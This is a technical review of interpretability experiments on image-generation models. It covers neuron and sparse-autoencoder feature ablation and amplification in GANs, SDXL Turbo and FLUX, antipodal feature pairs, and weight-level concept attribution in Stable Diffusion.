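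The follow-up repeated this at every position in 10,000 images, setting each unit to a level it exceeds only 1% of the time. Doors were again easy to add to buildings, especially on top of windows, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky. This makes it less likely that the original failures came from an unlucky choice of *k*.

Bau and colleagues inserted the door units at a sample of positions and measured how much the activations changed in each later layer, to see where the signal was lost. They divided each channel's change by that channel's usual magnitude so that channels with large values wouldn't dominate the average. The change was small in layer 4, then grew and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, inserting the units on a building had changed the activations more than inserting them near trees or sky.

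Bau and colleagues interpret this as later layers suppressing a door that doesn't fit its surroundings. The measurements show that processing after layer 4 depends on the context, but a smaller change in layer 14 could arise in two ways. Later layers might actively cancel the door signal when they receive a signal for sky. Or they might produce a door only when they receive signals for both door and wall, in which case the door signal lacks support but nothing cancels it. The researchers left open how the suppression works. An experimenter could test the second possibility by activating wall units along with the door units in a patch of sky.

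### What the two tests ran up against

Removal failed where the training photographs nearly always contain the object, and insertion failed where they hardly ever do. Neither failure means the units are irrelevant. Removing the chair units still shrank the chairs, and the door units that did nothing in the sky produced a door when the experimenters forced them on in a wall. Someone who had tested only the sky would have wrongly concluded that these units have nothing to do with doors.

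However, the removals and insertions aren't quite comparable. The removals covered the whole image, while the insertions covered a single position, and the clearest failures involve different objects. A closer comparison would ablate and insert the same door units at the same positions, then report each change from the untouched image separately.

These experiments also couldn't have found units that produce opposite effects, such as light and shadow, when pushed in opposite directions. Bau and colleagues never set a unit's activation below zero, and they measured results by the number of pixels an object covered, which can't be negative.

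### From neurons to learned features

*GAN Dissection* looked for objects in individual units, but several units usually contributed to each object. In the doctoral thesis *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau (2021) calls the idea that one neuron might represent one concept "simplistic" and deliberately starts from it. Bau later co-authored the SDXL Turbo study, in which Surkov and colleagues describe their interventions as similar to those in *GAN Dissection* but applied to sparse features instead of neurons.

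The change also made it possible to find features without segmentation labels. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from activations alone, so it can include a property that no segmentation model has a class for. Segmentation still helps in choosing among the features. In their editing benchmark, Surkov and colleagues use it to outline the relevant object in each image and select features that are active inside the outline. Edits with these features worked better than edits with neurons in eight of the nine categories. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved to another part of the picture.

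## How strong is the evidence that the two interventions give opposite images?

The claim that reversing and amplifying the same feature can give opposite images comes mainly from one picture of a sloth. Surkov and colleagues prompted SDXL Turbo for a cinematic shot of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. In each of the four blocks, they selected the nine features with the highest average activation on this prompt. They then regenerated the image with each feature reversed (β = −6) and again with it amplified (β = +6), producing 72 altered images from 36 features.

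### Light for shadow, and no tent for a tent

The opposites turned up in up.0.1, the "style" block. Surkov and colleagues found it remarkable that the two interventions are "often" counterparts there, and they named four of the nine features:

| Feature in up.0.1 | Pushed down (β = −6) | Pushed up (β = +6) |
|---|---|---|
| 3936 | blue | orange |
| 500 | light | shadow |
| 2727 | shadow | light |
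| 2314 | less grey hair | more brown hair |

The other features in the block fit this pattern less clearly. Three more mainly affect the glowing lights in the background, and Surkov and colleagues don't describe these effects as opposite. They also describe feature 1700 as a shadow feature, like 500, but leave it off the list of counterparts. Either reversing it didn't produce light, or the list is only a selection.

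In down.2.1, the "composition" block, pushing features down mostly removed things from the image. Pushing down feature 1674 removed strings of lights, and pushing down 3119 or 2345 removed some of them. The same intervention also removed umbrellas and tents (4608), people in the background (567), and the sloth's cartoon-like face (4539). Pushing down 4751 changed the type of suit, and pushing down 1226 changed the shirt. Pushing the same features up strengthened the corresponding elements and sometimes changed them.

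This is expected of features that represent tents and strings of lights, since a picture can't have fewer than zero of them, whereas brightness can rise or fall from its original value. The results in down.2.1 are therefore good evidence that the features matter, but they can't show that a feature has a visible opposite.

The four pairs in up.0.1 also aren't equally convincing. A shadow is a lack of light, so a scene that loses a shadow should look brighter, and the light that appeared when Surkov and colleagues reversed feature 500 may only be missing shadow. An image at β = −1 would help test this, because if the scene is already as bright at −1 as at −6, removing the feature explains the whole effect. Blue and orange are stronger evidence, because a scene that loses its orange should look neutral, unless the orange was hiding some blue. Feature 2314 is doubtful. If it controls the amount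 of hair, "less" and "more" are opposites, but less grey hair and more brown hair could both make the sloth browner, in which case both changes to the feature shifted its colour the same way.

Together, the results for features 500 and 2727 rule out one alternative explanation of the contrast, that every reversal in their block brightens the image. The two features were tested with the same prompt and strengths, yet reversing one gave light and reversing the other gave shadow.

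Another measurement makes it plausible that up.0.1 in particular contains such features. For each feature, Surkov and colleagues calculated the average colour of the pixels where it was active and how far those pixels were from that average. Out of a maximum of 765, the mean distance was 73.8 in up.0.1, between 84.7 and 86.3 in the other three blocks, and 90.7 for random images. Features in up.0.1 are thus somewhat more closely tied to a particular colour than those in the other blocks, and a colour can shift in more than one direction.

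The other two blocks add little evidence. In up.0.0, the six features that behaved as expected stand for party decorations (3603), the top of a tent (5005), suit buttons (775), an animal's lower jaw (153), collars (1550) and a bootie (564). Of the three that didn't, only the pavilion feature (2648) is a clear failure. Feature 1604 was active on the right part of the image, and it is hard to say what removing it should do to the picture. Surkov and colleagues give no label for 2221. In mid.0, where most of the changes were very subtle, several features mark a position, such as the border of the image, and these have no obvious opposite either.

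### How much one sloth can support

Surkov and colleagues say "often" but give no count. If the four named features are the complete list, the share is four in nine. Even if the nine features were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 14% to 79%. But they were the most active features for a prompt that asked for a cinematic shot, and Surkov and colleagues suspect that this phrase brought in the light and shadow features. A prompt for a passport photo might have produced a quite different list.

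The researchers also judged the images by eye, knowing which feature they had changed and in which direction. Someone who has just seen a shadow deepen at +6 may be quicker to notice light at −6. The numerical measures, LPIPS and pixel distances, can't show whether the two changes are opposite because they have no sign. Splitting a signed measure, such as average brightness, into odd and even parts would be fairly easy and more informative.

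Small pushes in opposite directions have opposite effects by default, so the four pairs are surprising only because the effects apparently remained opposite for pushes of six times the feature's own activation. But the case study includes no strengths between the original and either extreme, so we can't tell whether the light grew steadily or appeared suddenly somewhere on the way to −6.

Finally, the images come from the researchers' first working autoencoders, which allow ten active features per position. For their editing benchmark, they used later autoencoders that allow 160. These may well divide up lighting and colour differently, and the four features might not appear in the same form.

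### Randomly chosen features

Another set of images from the same study is better for judging how often the two interventions give opposite images. Surkov and colleagues took the first six and last six features in each block's dictionary. The autoencoders start from random values, so a feature's place in the dictionary is arbitrary, and these 48 features are in effect a random sample. For each feature, they show two or three images that activate it strongly, each placed between a version with the feature suppressed and a version with it enhanced.

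This sample is a better test than the sloth example because nobody chose the features to suit a prompt, and each feature appears in more than one image. But Surkov and colleagues don't give the value of β for these images or discuss whether the suppressed and enhanced versions look like opposites, so the sample neither supports nor weakens the claim that the two interventions often give opposite images.

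It is hard to judge by eye whether ablating and amplifying a feature give opposite images. The prompts that activated the twelve up.0.1 features include an aerial view of a beach, a politician speaking to the media, an old rug, a glass of green juice and a diamond ring. For most of these, it isn't clear what the opposite would be. A viewer could probably read some contrast into almost any pair of altered images. Choosing the measurement before looking at the images would prevent this.

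The researchers also show features they selected by hand, including ones for leopard print, tiger stripes and giraffe patterns in up.0.1. Tiger stripes can be strong or faint but have no opposite, so even a perfectly accurate feature for them wouldn't produce opposites like light and shadow.

### Two methods that mostly push upwards

Later studies often steer images along an axis, such as from young to old. This does not necessarily test one feature in both directions.

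He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, worked with diffusion models that generate faces, dogs or churches. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the U-Net's bottleneck. They then trained a linear map from the feature coefficients to a change in the activations that would, for example, make a face smile. In their main tests they used only the feature with the largest weight for the concept, and added

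change in activations = α × the feature's coefficient × a vector learned for that feature

This vector isn't the feature's decoder direction. He and colleagues trained the map to bring about the desired change, using CLIP to evaluate the result. If a face then smiles, the training has worked, but we learn less about what the autoencoder's feature does by itself. Setting α to 0 leaves the image unedited, so it isn't an ablation. He and colleagues list only positive strengths, from 16 for a Gothic church to 160 for narrow eyes.

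Their score for a successful edit also doesn't show whether the target attribute increased or decreased. It divides the average absolute change in that attribute, as measured by a classifier, by the average absolute change in the other attributes. If half the faces gained two points of smile and the other half lost two, the average absolute change would be two, the same as if every face had gained two. For smiling, tested on 32 faces, the method scored 4.47 and the best of five alternatives scored 3.36. With another classifier, the method scored 3.24 and the best alternative 4.52. He and colleagues advise comparing scores only when they come from the same classifier.

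When He and colleagues changed a single feature and raised the strength α, the target and the other attributes both changed more, roughly in proportion to each other. This resembles the steady response expected from small changes, but the result covers only one side of zero. The study's example of steering from −2 to 2 uses a direction from Asyrp, an older method that learns a direction for a concept without an autoencoder. The smile became stronger along that series, but the person's identity, hairstyle and apparent gender changed too.

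The bias study *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* comes closer to testing autoencoder features themselves. Its method, DiffLens, ranks features by how strongly they influence a classifier for gender, age or race, and multiplies the coefficients of the top 30. A multiplier of 0 would be a true ablation, but the multipliers the researchers list run from 1.4 to 5, which all amplify the features.

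The effects were large. In 10,000 faces from a model that takes no prompt, a measure of how far the split between men and women was from even fell from 0.226 to 0.002. The researchers could also reverse the original ratio of about three men to seven women, or produce almost only men or almost only women. But they used different features for each direction, scaling up "male" features to make a face more masculine and "female" features to make it more feminine. They did the same with "young" and "old". The resulting faces change smoothly from one end to the other, so someone who saw only the images could easily think that a single feature had been scaled up and down.

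### Reversals in a diffusion transformer

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) tests two-way pushes more directly, on a newer model. It studies FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion transformer that keeps separate streams of activations for the image and the prompt. The paper takes its features from *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. The researchers multiply a feature's coefficient by α, so α = 1 leaves it unchanged and α = 0 would ablate it. In the experiments they call suppression, α lies between −15 and −80. A coefficient of 2 then becomes a value between −30 and −160, so these experiments reverse the feature, and the reversals are nominally much stronger than those in the sloth images.

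For many of the experiments, people compared the original and altered images without knowing which intervention had produced them. This removes one of the main weaknesses of the sloth study. Each row below refers to a small group of related features that the researchers changed together:

| Features and prompts | α | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" features, cat prompts | −60 | 36 | the cat disappeared in 88.9% |
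| "Dog" features, dog prompts | −60 | 36 | the dog disappeared in 29 images, a cat appeared in 1 |
| Baseball-context features, baseball-bat prompts | −15 | 48 | the object kept its shape but was no longer a baseball bat in 87.5% |
| The same features, prompts with an ambiguous "bat" | +30 | 30 | baseball appeared in 33% |
| The same features, prompts with an ambiguous "bat" | +100 | 30 | baseball appeared in 70% |

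The dog result is a reason not to expect opposites everywhere. Pushing the dog features far below zero usually removed the dog, but it almost never produced a cat, which people might think of as the dog's counterpart. Mazur and colleagues turned dogs into cats in 36.1% of the images only by also reversing a second feature, which was active on the word "dog" and suppressed cat features.

The baseball features, which are active on words such as "batter" and "glove", are the best-documented case here of the same features being pushed in both directions. Reversing them turned a baseball bat into a plain wooden stick, while boosting them turned the flying animal that the model usually draws for "a bat" into a baseball scene. But the prompts were different, so the two changes started from different images. The contrast is also between more and less baseball, so it resembles the tents example more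 than the light and shadow one.

Colour allows a closer comparison with the sloth. When Mazur and colleagues reversed the red features for a red apple, most of the apples turned green. Green is the opposite of red on some colour scales, but it is also a common colour for apples. Three more prompts help separate these explanations. When asked for a white stop sign, a black ladybug or a blue pomegranate, the model tends to draw the object in red. Reversing a red feature together with three related features from the prompt stream gave the requested colour in 26 to 30 of 30 images for each prompt. White, black and blue can't all be the opposite of red, so in this model the prompt or the object's usual appearance seems to determine which colour replaces it.

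This raises a doubt about feature 3936 in the sloth image. Reversing the feature gave blue, but SDXL Turbo may put blue into that scene whenever orange is missing. Repeating the test on scenes with different default colours would show whether the blue depends on the feature or the scene.

Reversing the red feature by itself did much less. Over eight prompts and 240 images, the share that stayed red fell only from 62.9% to 43.8%, even at α = −80. For the apple, reversing red changed the colour, but boosting blue had no visible effect. The apple results come from only five random starts, and Mazur and colleagues didn't repeat them on a larger set.

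The result closest to a real opposite in this model involves position. For a prompt with a red house on the left and a blue car on the right, reversing a feature for "left" at α = −30 mirrored the composition. This is a bigger change than one would expect if the word "left" had only stopped having an effect, because the prompt still asked for the car on the right. But two objects can be arranged side by side in only a few ways, so a house that is no longer on the left will often end up on the right.

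Mazur and colleagues also pushed five features for aspects of watercolour in both directions, using the same prompt. At α = −15 a painted cat became more realistic, and at +15 the washes became looser and the colours spilled. The cat itself stayed the same. The other experiments mostly don't test both directions like this, but nobody scored these images blind, and the researchers present them only as an illustration.

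In a control from another experiment in the same study, reversing two features that contributed little to the target left all 85 images unchanged, even at α = −30. This suggests that such an extreme multiplier alone isn't enough to change the image. But the control only covers features with weak effects, so it can't rule out that a strong feature pushed this far does something it never does in normal use.

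None of these results for diffusion models includes a true ablation:

| Study | No change | True ablation | Strengths in the results above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surkov and colleagues | 0 | −1 | −6 and +6 |
| He and colleagues | 0 | not on this scale | 16 to 160 |
| *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* | 1 | 0 | 1.4 to 5 |
| Mazur and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −80 to −15, and +15 to +100 |

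Except in He and colleagues' method, which adds a separately learned vector, an experimenter could produce the missing image by changing a single number.

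## Why would suppressing a feature produce its opposite and not just its absence?

A modulation factor of −6 takes a feature's coefficient from *S* to −5*S*, so, as expected, the image changes more than it would if the feature were absent. It's harder to explain why the change makes sense to a viewer. In the sloth image, reversing a shadow feature produced light, when it could have produced noise or a smear.

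### Three explanations and their predictions

The simplest explanation is that a negative amount of a feature has the opposite effect on later layers from a positive amount. Suppose a later layer darkens a patch by 4 units of brightness for each unit of a shadow feature. A coefficient of 2 darkens the patch by 8, 0 leaves it unchanged, and −10 brightens it by 40. A layer that only multiplies its input by fixed weights behaves this way, but in a layer that cuts off negative values, −10 would have the same effect as 0. Surkov and colleagues point out that the neurons in SDXL Turbo's transformer blocks can take both positive and negative values, so a change of sign could well carry through to the image.

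Another possibility is that SDXL Turbo stores light and shadow in opposite directions along a single line in its activations. The autoencoder can't use negative coefficients, so it would need two features with opposite decoder directions to cover the line. Subtracting a lot of the shadow feature would then amount to adding the light feature. Later layers would have received that signal many times in training, so the result should look natural.

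The remaining explanation is that some properties can't be absent. A picture can have no tent in it, but a visible surface always has some brightness and colour. Ablating a shadow feature therefore leaves a patch with whatever brightness the other features supply, and in a well-lit scene that makes the patch brighter. A viewer would call this the opposite of shadow even if the feature's coefficient never went below zero.

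| Explanation | Shadowed patch at β = −1 | Shadowed patch at β = −6 | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers respond to negative amounts | shadow gone, ordinary lighting | brighter than ordinary | no partner feature needed |
| Two features have opposite directions | shadow gone, ordinary lighting | brighter than ordinary, as if the light feature were active | decoder directions nearly opposite |
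| The property has no neutral value | as light as the other features make it | much the same as at −1 | the replacement varies with the scene |

These explanations can be true together. For example, a model may store brightness along a line because every surface has some brightness, and its later layers may respond in both directions along that line. An experiment can establish how much each one contributes to the effect in a given image.

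One useful number is the share of the change that has already happened at β = −1:

share = [*m*(−1) − *m*(0)] / [*m*(−6) − *m*(0)]

Here *m* is a measurement such as the brightness of the patch. In the invented example above, suppose the patch starts at 100. Ablation raises it to 108 and reversal at −6 raises it to 148, so the share is 8/48, or one sixth. If later layers ignored negative amounts, reversal would also raise the patch only to 108, and the share would be 1. A share near 0 would mean that the feature contributed little at its natural strength and that almost all the brightening came from pushing it past zero. Brightness has an upper limit, which can inflate the share, so an experimenter should also try a few strengths between ablation and −6.

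### Why the opposites appeared in the colour and style block

The opposites appeared in the "style" block, up.0.1, which fits the argument that suppressing a feature produces its opposite when the property has no neutral value. This block supplies colour and texture, which every picture must have in some form, whereas the tents and strings of lights from the "composition" block can be absent.

A measurement by Surkov and colleagues gives this some support. They used CLIP to compare their empty-prompt images with the word "texture". The average similarity was 0.20 for up.0.1, 0.16 for down.2.1 and 0.13 for random images, while photographs of real textures scored 0.18. Features in up.0.1 therefore seem to fill surfaces more than they add objects. But up.0.0 also scored 0.18, and its features represent buttons, collars and similar details, so a high score doesn't show that a feature's property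 lacks a neutral value.

The FLUX.1 results of Mazur and colleagues also support this explanation. The colour that replaced red varied with the prompt, as expected if the surface had to have some colour.

This argument only partly explains the mirrored pair in the sloth image. It explains why suppressing a shadow feature leaves light behind and suppressing a light feature leaves shadow behind, but it doesn't predict that a push to −6 should have a stronger effect than a push to −1. If the light at −6 is much stronger than at −1, something else must be adding it.

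### Features that come in opposite pairs

The best evidence that autoencoders learn opposed features comes from language models. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied *dense* features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more often than most features in a sparse autoencoder. Many of the dense features came in *antipodal* pairs, with nearly opposite directions, as if the autoencoder had used two features to cover one line.

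To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each feature *i* an *antipodality score*:

score(*i*) = the highest value, over all other features *j*, of cos(encoder *i*, encoder *j*) × cos(decoder *i*, decoder *j*)

The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The encoder direction determines which activations switch a feature on. Two features' score is the product of their encoder and decoder cosines, so cosines of −0.95 and −0.98 give a score of 0.93. Two near-copies of one feature would also score high, because both cosines would be close to 1. Sun and colleagues checked for this and found that scores approached 1 only when both cosines were close to −1.

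Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held in Google's Gemma 2 and OpenAI's GPT-2, and in autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients, the type Surkov and colleagues trained on SDXL Turbo.

The dense features also seem to reflect something in the language model itself. Sun and colleagues took Gemma 2's activations, removed all the directions that the dense features span, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of less active features had no such effect. If dense features were only a by-product of training the autoencoder, the new one should have produced them again.

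It isn't clear that this carries over to features 500 and 2727. SDXL Turbo's autoencoders allow at most ten active features out of 5,120 at each position, so the average feature is active at no more than 0.2% of positions. A feature active at 30% of positions would be about 150 times as common as the average. The language-model evidence makes a pair likely if shadow and light features are that common, but it is of little use if they are rare.

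### When one quantity needs two features

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) worked out when an autoencoder should split one quantity into two opposed features. The analysis uses an idealised dictionary that encodes a single number with non-negative coefficients. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients. The dictionary can also add a constant offset, as the SDXL Turbo autoencoders do.

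Dorrell proves that the best solution never needs more than two features, and that if it uses two, they point in opposite directions. The number depends on how often the quantity is at its minimum. When the penalty is small, the quantity gets one feature if it is at its minimum at least half the time, and two otherwise.

Suppose the brightness at five positions is 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9, and the penalty is the sum of the feature coefficients. With an offset of 1, a single feature can cover every position using coefficients 0, 1, 3, 5 and 8, which add up to 17. With an offset of 4, one feature covers the brighter positions with 2 and 5, and an opposite feature covers the darker ones with 3 and 2. These add up to 12, so the pair has the lower penalty. Now suppose we measure how tent-like the positions are and get 0, 0, 0, 2 and 5. Here a single feature with an offset of 0 has the lower penalty, 7,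 compared with 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 9 for a pair with an offset of 2.

The best offset in this setting is the median. If most values are at the minimum, the median is there too, and all the other values lie on one side of it. In Dorrell's proof, another feature helps if and only if some reconstruction error exceeds the penalty strength λ. With one feature, the error at the minimum is λ(1 − *q*)/*q*, where *q* is the share of values at the minimum. This is 0.25λ for *q* = 0.8, so one feature is enough, but 3λ for *q* = 0.25, so a second one helps.

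The theory links the pairs to the difference between surfaces and tents. A dictionary should give tents one feature with no opposite, because most positions in most images contain no tent, but it should give brightness a pair, because brightness is rarely at its minimum. The theory also makes "absence" more exact. When neither the light feature nor the shadow feature is active, the offset and the other features set the brightness, and the patch should look neither dark nor bright. An ablation at β = −1 should therefore return a shadowed patch to ordinary lighting.

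Dorrell's result doesn't cover the SDXL Turbo autoencoders, though, because they limit the number of active features and don't penalise the size of the coefficients. The pressure towards a pair of features is probably similar, since a single brightness feature would be one of the ten active features nearly everywhere, while a pair frees that place wherever brightness is close to the offset. Lighting also varies in more than one way, and Dorrell shows that with several dimensions, a wide dictionary tends to assign one feature to each ray of data leading away from the offset. Data in the shape of a cross gives four features, which form two opposite pairs. Data on three arms at 120 degrees would give three features with pairwise cosines of −0.5, none of which would have an exact opposite.

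### One feature with a sign

If the two features in an antipodal pair point in opposite directions along one line, an autoencoder that allows negative coefficients should need only one feature for that line. Dorrell reports that antipodal pairs disappear with AbsoluteTopK, a rule that keeps the coefficients with the largest absolute values.

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) built another version in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Each feature has one decoder direction, and its coefficient is exactly zero within a range around zero called the dead zone, positive above it and negative below it. If a fraction *p* of the features in an ordinary dictionary of size *H* form exact pairs, the signed dictionary needs only *H*(1 − *p*/2) features. With 5,120 features and a tenth of them in pairs, that would be 4,864.

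Wieciech and colleagues tested this at three places in each of two language models. Signed dictionaries with 16,384 features reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary ones with 32,768. The share of signed features that were active often enough on both sides of zero to measure ranged from 4% to 77%.

Reversing a feature in an autoencoder like this can produce a coefficient that also occurs naturally. Training one on up.0.1 would show whether a single feature takes negative values in shadow and positive values in light. If so, the "opposite" at −6 would be the negative side of a quantity that the model normally uses.

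### Opposite directions without opposite meanings

In a blinded audit by Wieciech and colleagues, however, a judge could rarely name the meanings of a signed feature's two sides as opposites. The same was true of nearly antipodal pairs in ordinary autoencoders. One signed feature contrasted "Parent Revolution" with words about Murdoch-owned media.

A dictionary can save space by giving two unrelated properties to the two sides of one feature, provided they don't occur together. If the properties are equally common and their directions have a cosine of *c* (zero or below), the best shared direction loses a fraction (1 + *c*)/2 of their signal. The loss is zero for exact opposites, 10% at a cosine of −0.8, and 50% at right angles.

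A model can represent more features than it has dimensions by storing some of them in opposite directions. This happened in Bal's toy network, where some features ended up in antipodal pairs even though they were independent random numbers with no opposite meanings. Bal found five such pairs among the features that did nothing when ablated but could still steer the output, and attributes this to the geometry of the pairs. The matching ignores sign, so a decoder direction that points towards one member of a pair also counts as a match for the other. The encoder switches the feature on for only one of them, but subtracting the decoder direction can still produce the other.

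Reversing one feature can imitate a second feature. If SDXL Turbo stored tigers and kitchens in opposite directions along one line to save space, reversing a tiger feature might produce a kitchen. A coherent new element in the image would show that the two share a line, but not that they are opposites in any other sense.

Some pairs of directions don't have fixed meanings. Sun and colleagues describe a pair in Gemma 2 that seemed to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, but healthcare and a press conference in another. To test such pairs, they removed both directions from the activations, added one back at twice its earlier strength, and used a language model to classify which direction the resulting text resembled. For the pairs that steered best, 2–5% of cases were unclear when the classifier was given examples from the same text, compared with 53–80% when the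 examples came from other texts.

Wieciech and colleagues also found that a single signed feature could be used to steer a model in both directions, whereas a pair of "opposite" non-negative features could not. This is evidence that subtracting one member of a pair doesn't always have the same effect as adding the other. The two effects may be more alike for light and shadow, which are opposites in the world and perhaps also in the activations. However, all of these results come from language models and toy models, and none of them involved measuring changes to an image.

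### Testing features 500 and 2727

Features 500 and 2727 had the same two effects in the opposite order, so they are the obvious candidates for an antipodal pair. Surkov and colleagues don't report the cosine between the two features' decoder directions, but it is easy to compute from the autoencoders they released.

Two random directions in 1,280 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. A value of −0.3 would therefore be well outside what chance produces, but it would still be far too weak to make the features interchangeable. Suppose feature 500 has a coefficient of 2, so that β = −6 takes it to −10. How much of this acts like feature 2727 depends on the cosine:

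| Cosine between 500 and 2727 | Amount along 2727's direction | Amount at right angles to it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 | 0 |
| −0.95 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| −0.5 | 5 | 8.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

Even at −0.95, the remainder is 3.1, which is larger than the feature's natural coefficient of 2 and could change the image in ways that feature 2727 wouldn't.

Feature 2727 can be the almost exact opposite of only one of the two shadow features, 500 and 1700, unless the dictionary contains near-copies. If both had a cosine of −0.95 with 2727, their cosine with each other would have to be at least about 0.8. A cosine near zero between 500 and 2727 wouldn't rule out an opposite for 500, because it might be another feature in the dictionary, which the antipodality score would find.

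Comparing the published images at −6 and +6 is not a good substitute, because scaling acts only where a feature is already active. Even if features 500 and 2727 were exact opposites, reversing 500 would brighten the parts of the sloth that were in shadow, while amplifying 2727 would brighten the parts that were already lit.

A fairer test would use feature 500's activation map for both interventions. This needs no new method, since Surkov and colleagues note that the map in their scaling formula can be chosen freely. The experimenter would ablate 500, add 2727 at the same positions with a coefficient of 5*S*, and compare the result with 500 at β = −6. If the two features' directions are exact opposites, both interventions add the same vector, so the images must be identical. If the cosine between them is near zero and both images still show light, SDXL Turbo has two separate ways of brightening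 a patch, and the negative-amounts explanation becomes more plausible than the pair explanation.

Even if the two features are a pair, showing how much of the light the pair explains would still require images at β = −1, ideally of scenes as different as a dim room and a sunny beach. At β = −1, the lighting should depend on the scene, while any extra light from making β more negative should appear in both scenes.

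## Can removing part of a model strengthen a concept?

Opposite effects can come from different parts of a model, as well as from pushing one feature in two directions. When they come from different parts, ablation alone may reveal both. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, found parts of Stable Diffusion whose removal makes an object rarer in the images, and other parts whose removal makes it more common. They call these *positive* and *negative components*, and their method CAD, short for component attribution of diffusion models.

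The components are individual weights, the fixed numbers by which a network multiplies its activations. A feature's coefficient varies from image to image, and an experimenter usually ablates it in one image at a time. A weight is the same for every prompt, so setting it to zero changes the model and can affect every image it generates afterwards.

### A weight times its gradient

CAD adapts *component attribution*, which Shah, Ilyas and Mądry introduced in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024). Each component gets a score, and the scores of the components that remain after an ablation, plus a constant, should add up to the model's output. Shah and colleagues estimated the scores for three image classifiers by ablating between 50,000 and 200,000 random sets of components and fitting a regression. That would be very slow for a diffusion model, which runs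 its network many times to make one image. Nguyen and colleagues use a formula instead:

score of weight *w* = *w* × ∂*J*/∂*w*

Here *J* is a measure of how strongly the model produces the concept, and ∂*J*/∂*w* is its gradient, the rate at which *J* changes as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −*w*. If *J* followed a straight line over that distance, the result would be

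*J* after zeroing ≈ *J* before − *w* × ∂*J*/∂*w*

The score therefore estimates how much *J* falls when the weight is set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 has a score of 0.1, so zeroing it should lower *J* by about 0.1. With a gradient of −0.2, the same weight has a score of −0.1, and zeroing it should raise *J*. The score's sign depends on both the weight and the gradient, so a weight of −0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 also has a score of +0.1.

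The same score also predicts the effect of rescaling the weight. If the new weight is (1 + β)*w*, *J* changes by about β times the score under the small-change approximation, so doubling a weight (β = 1) should have the opposite effect to zeroing it (β = −1). Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) had used this multiplier in *SNIP* to decide which weights to delete to shrink a network. They ignored the sign because they wanted to keep any weight with a large effect, but Nguyen and colleagues need it to separate promoting weights from suppressing ones.

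A linear estimate can be badly wrong when a weight is moved all the way to zero. Suppose *J* = −(*w* − 1)² and the weight is 1.5. The gradient is −1 and the score is −1.5, so the estimate is that zeroing the weight will raise *J* by 1.5. Instead, *J* falls from −0.25 to −1. Reducing the weight slightly would raise *J*, but *J* peaks at a weight of 1 and falls as the weight drops further.

Nguyen and colleagues checked the approximation by zeroing 1,000 small random sets of weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and found a high correlation between the predicted and actual changes in *J*. This supports the approximation, but the editing experiments choose the weights with the most extreme scores, where it may be less accurate. Shah and colleagues had also tried this kind of score, as a baseline. When they ablated 5% of the filters in an ImageNet classifier, none of their baselines reached a correlation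 above 0.34 with the real outcomes, while the regression reached 0.65. CAD zeroes only 0.1% of its components, but these are single weights rather than whole filters, so the two results aren't directly comparable, and the images are a better test than either correlation.

### Fewer springers, more chain saws

To erase an object, Nguyen and colleagues define *J* by how much the prompt matters:

*J* = average of ‖prediction without prompt − prediction with prompt‖²

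They compute the scores on noisy versions of images that the model generated for that object. Zeroing the highest-scoring weights should make the model's response to "parachute" more like its response to an empty prompt.

They tested this on ten kinds of object, setting 0.1% of the weights to zero each time. They then generated 500 images of each kind and used ResNet50, an image classifier, to check whether each image showed the requested object. The main results come from the U-Net's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

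Strengthening an object uses a different *J*:

*J* = −average of ‖actual noise − prediction with prompt‖²

This is the negative of the model's training error on five real photographs of the object. Zeroing the weights with the most negative scores should reduce that error.

| Object | Weights zeroed | Images of it recognised | Images of the other nine classes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| English springer (a dog) | positive | 93.8% → 1.4% | 76.4% → 71.9% |
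| Parachute | positive | 96.2% → 2.0% | 76.2% → 68.9% |
| Chain saw | positive | 69.0% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 69.2% |
| Chain saw | negative | 69.0% → 98.2% | 79.2% → 76.3% |
| Cassette player | negative | 7.2% → 27.6% | 86.1% → 82.4% |
| Church | negative | 76.2% → 93.8% | 78.4% → 74.4% |
| Gas pump | negative | 79.0% → 94.6% | 78.1% → 77.3% |
| Tench (a fish) | negative | 80.4% → 93.4% | 77.9% → 77.6% |

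Across the ten erasures, average recognition of the erased object fell from 78.2% to 1.8%, while average recognition of the other objects fell from 78.2% to 71.2%. The drop for the other objects ranged from 3 points when the golf ball was erased to almost 14 when the garbage truck was erased. I would not call this drop negligible, but it is far smaller than the drop for the erased object, so general damage can't explain the erasures.

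The same procedure did cause general damage when applied to some other layers. In the residual connections, it reduced recognition of the target to 19.0% and of everything else to 20.9%. When Nguyen and colleagues zeroed the highest-scoring cross-attention weights for "parachute", the classifier recognised 54.2% of the parachutes but only 36.6% of the other objects. Those weights mattered more to the other objects than to parachutes, which can't be seen from a score computed for parachutes alone.

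The gains from zeroing negative weights are harder to explain as damage, because random damage would rarely improve a model's images of chain saws. But Nguyen and colleagues do not report whether zeroing randomly chosen weights produces similar gains. Bau and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they removed flaws from GAN images. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the five photographs from those that ResNet50 classified correctly, then used ResNet50 to score the results. Some of the improvement may therefore come from objects becoming easier for ResNet50 to recognise, rather than from missing objects appearing.

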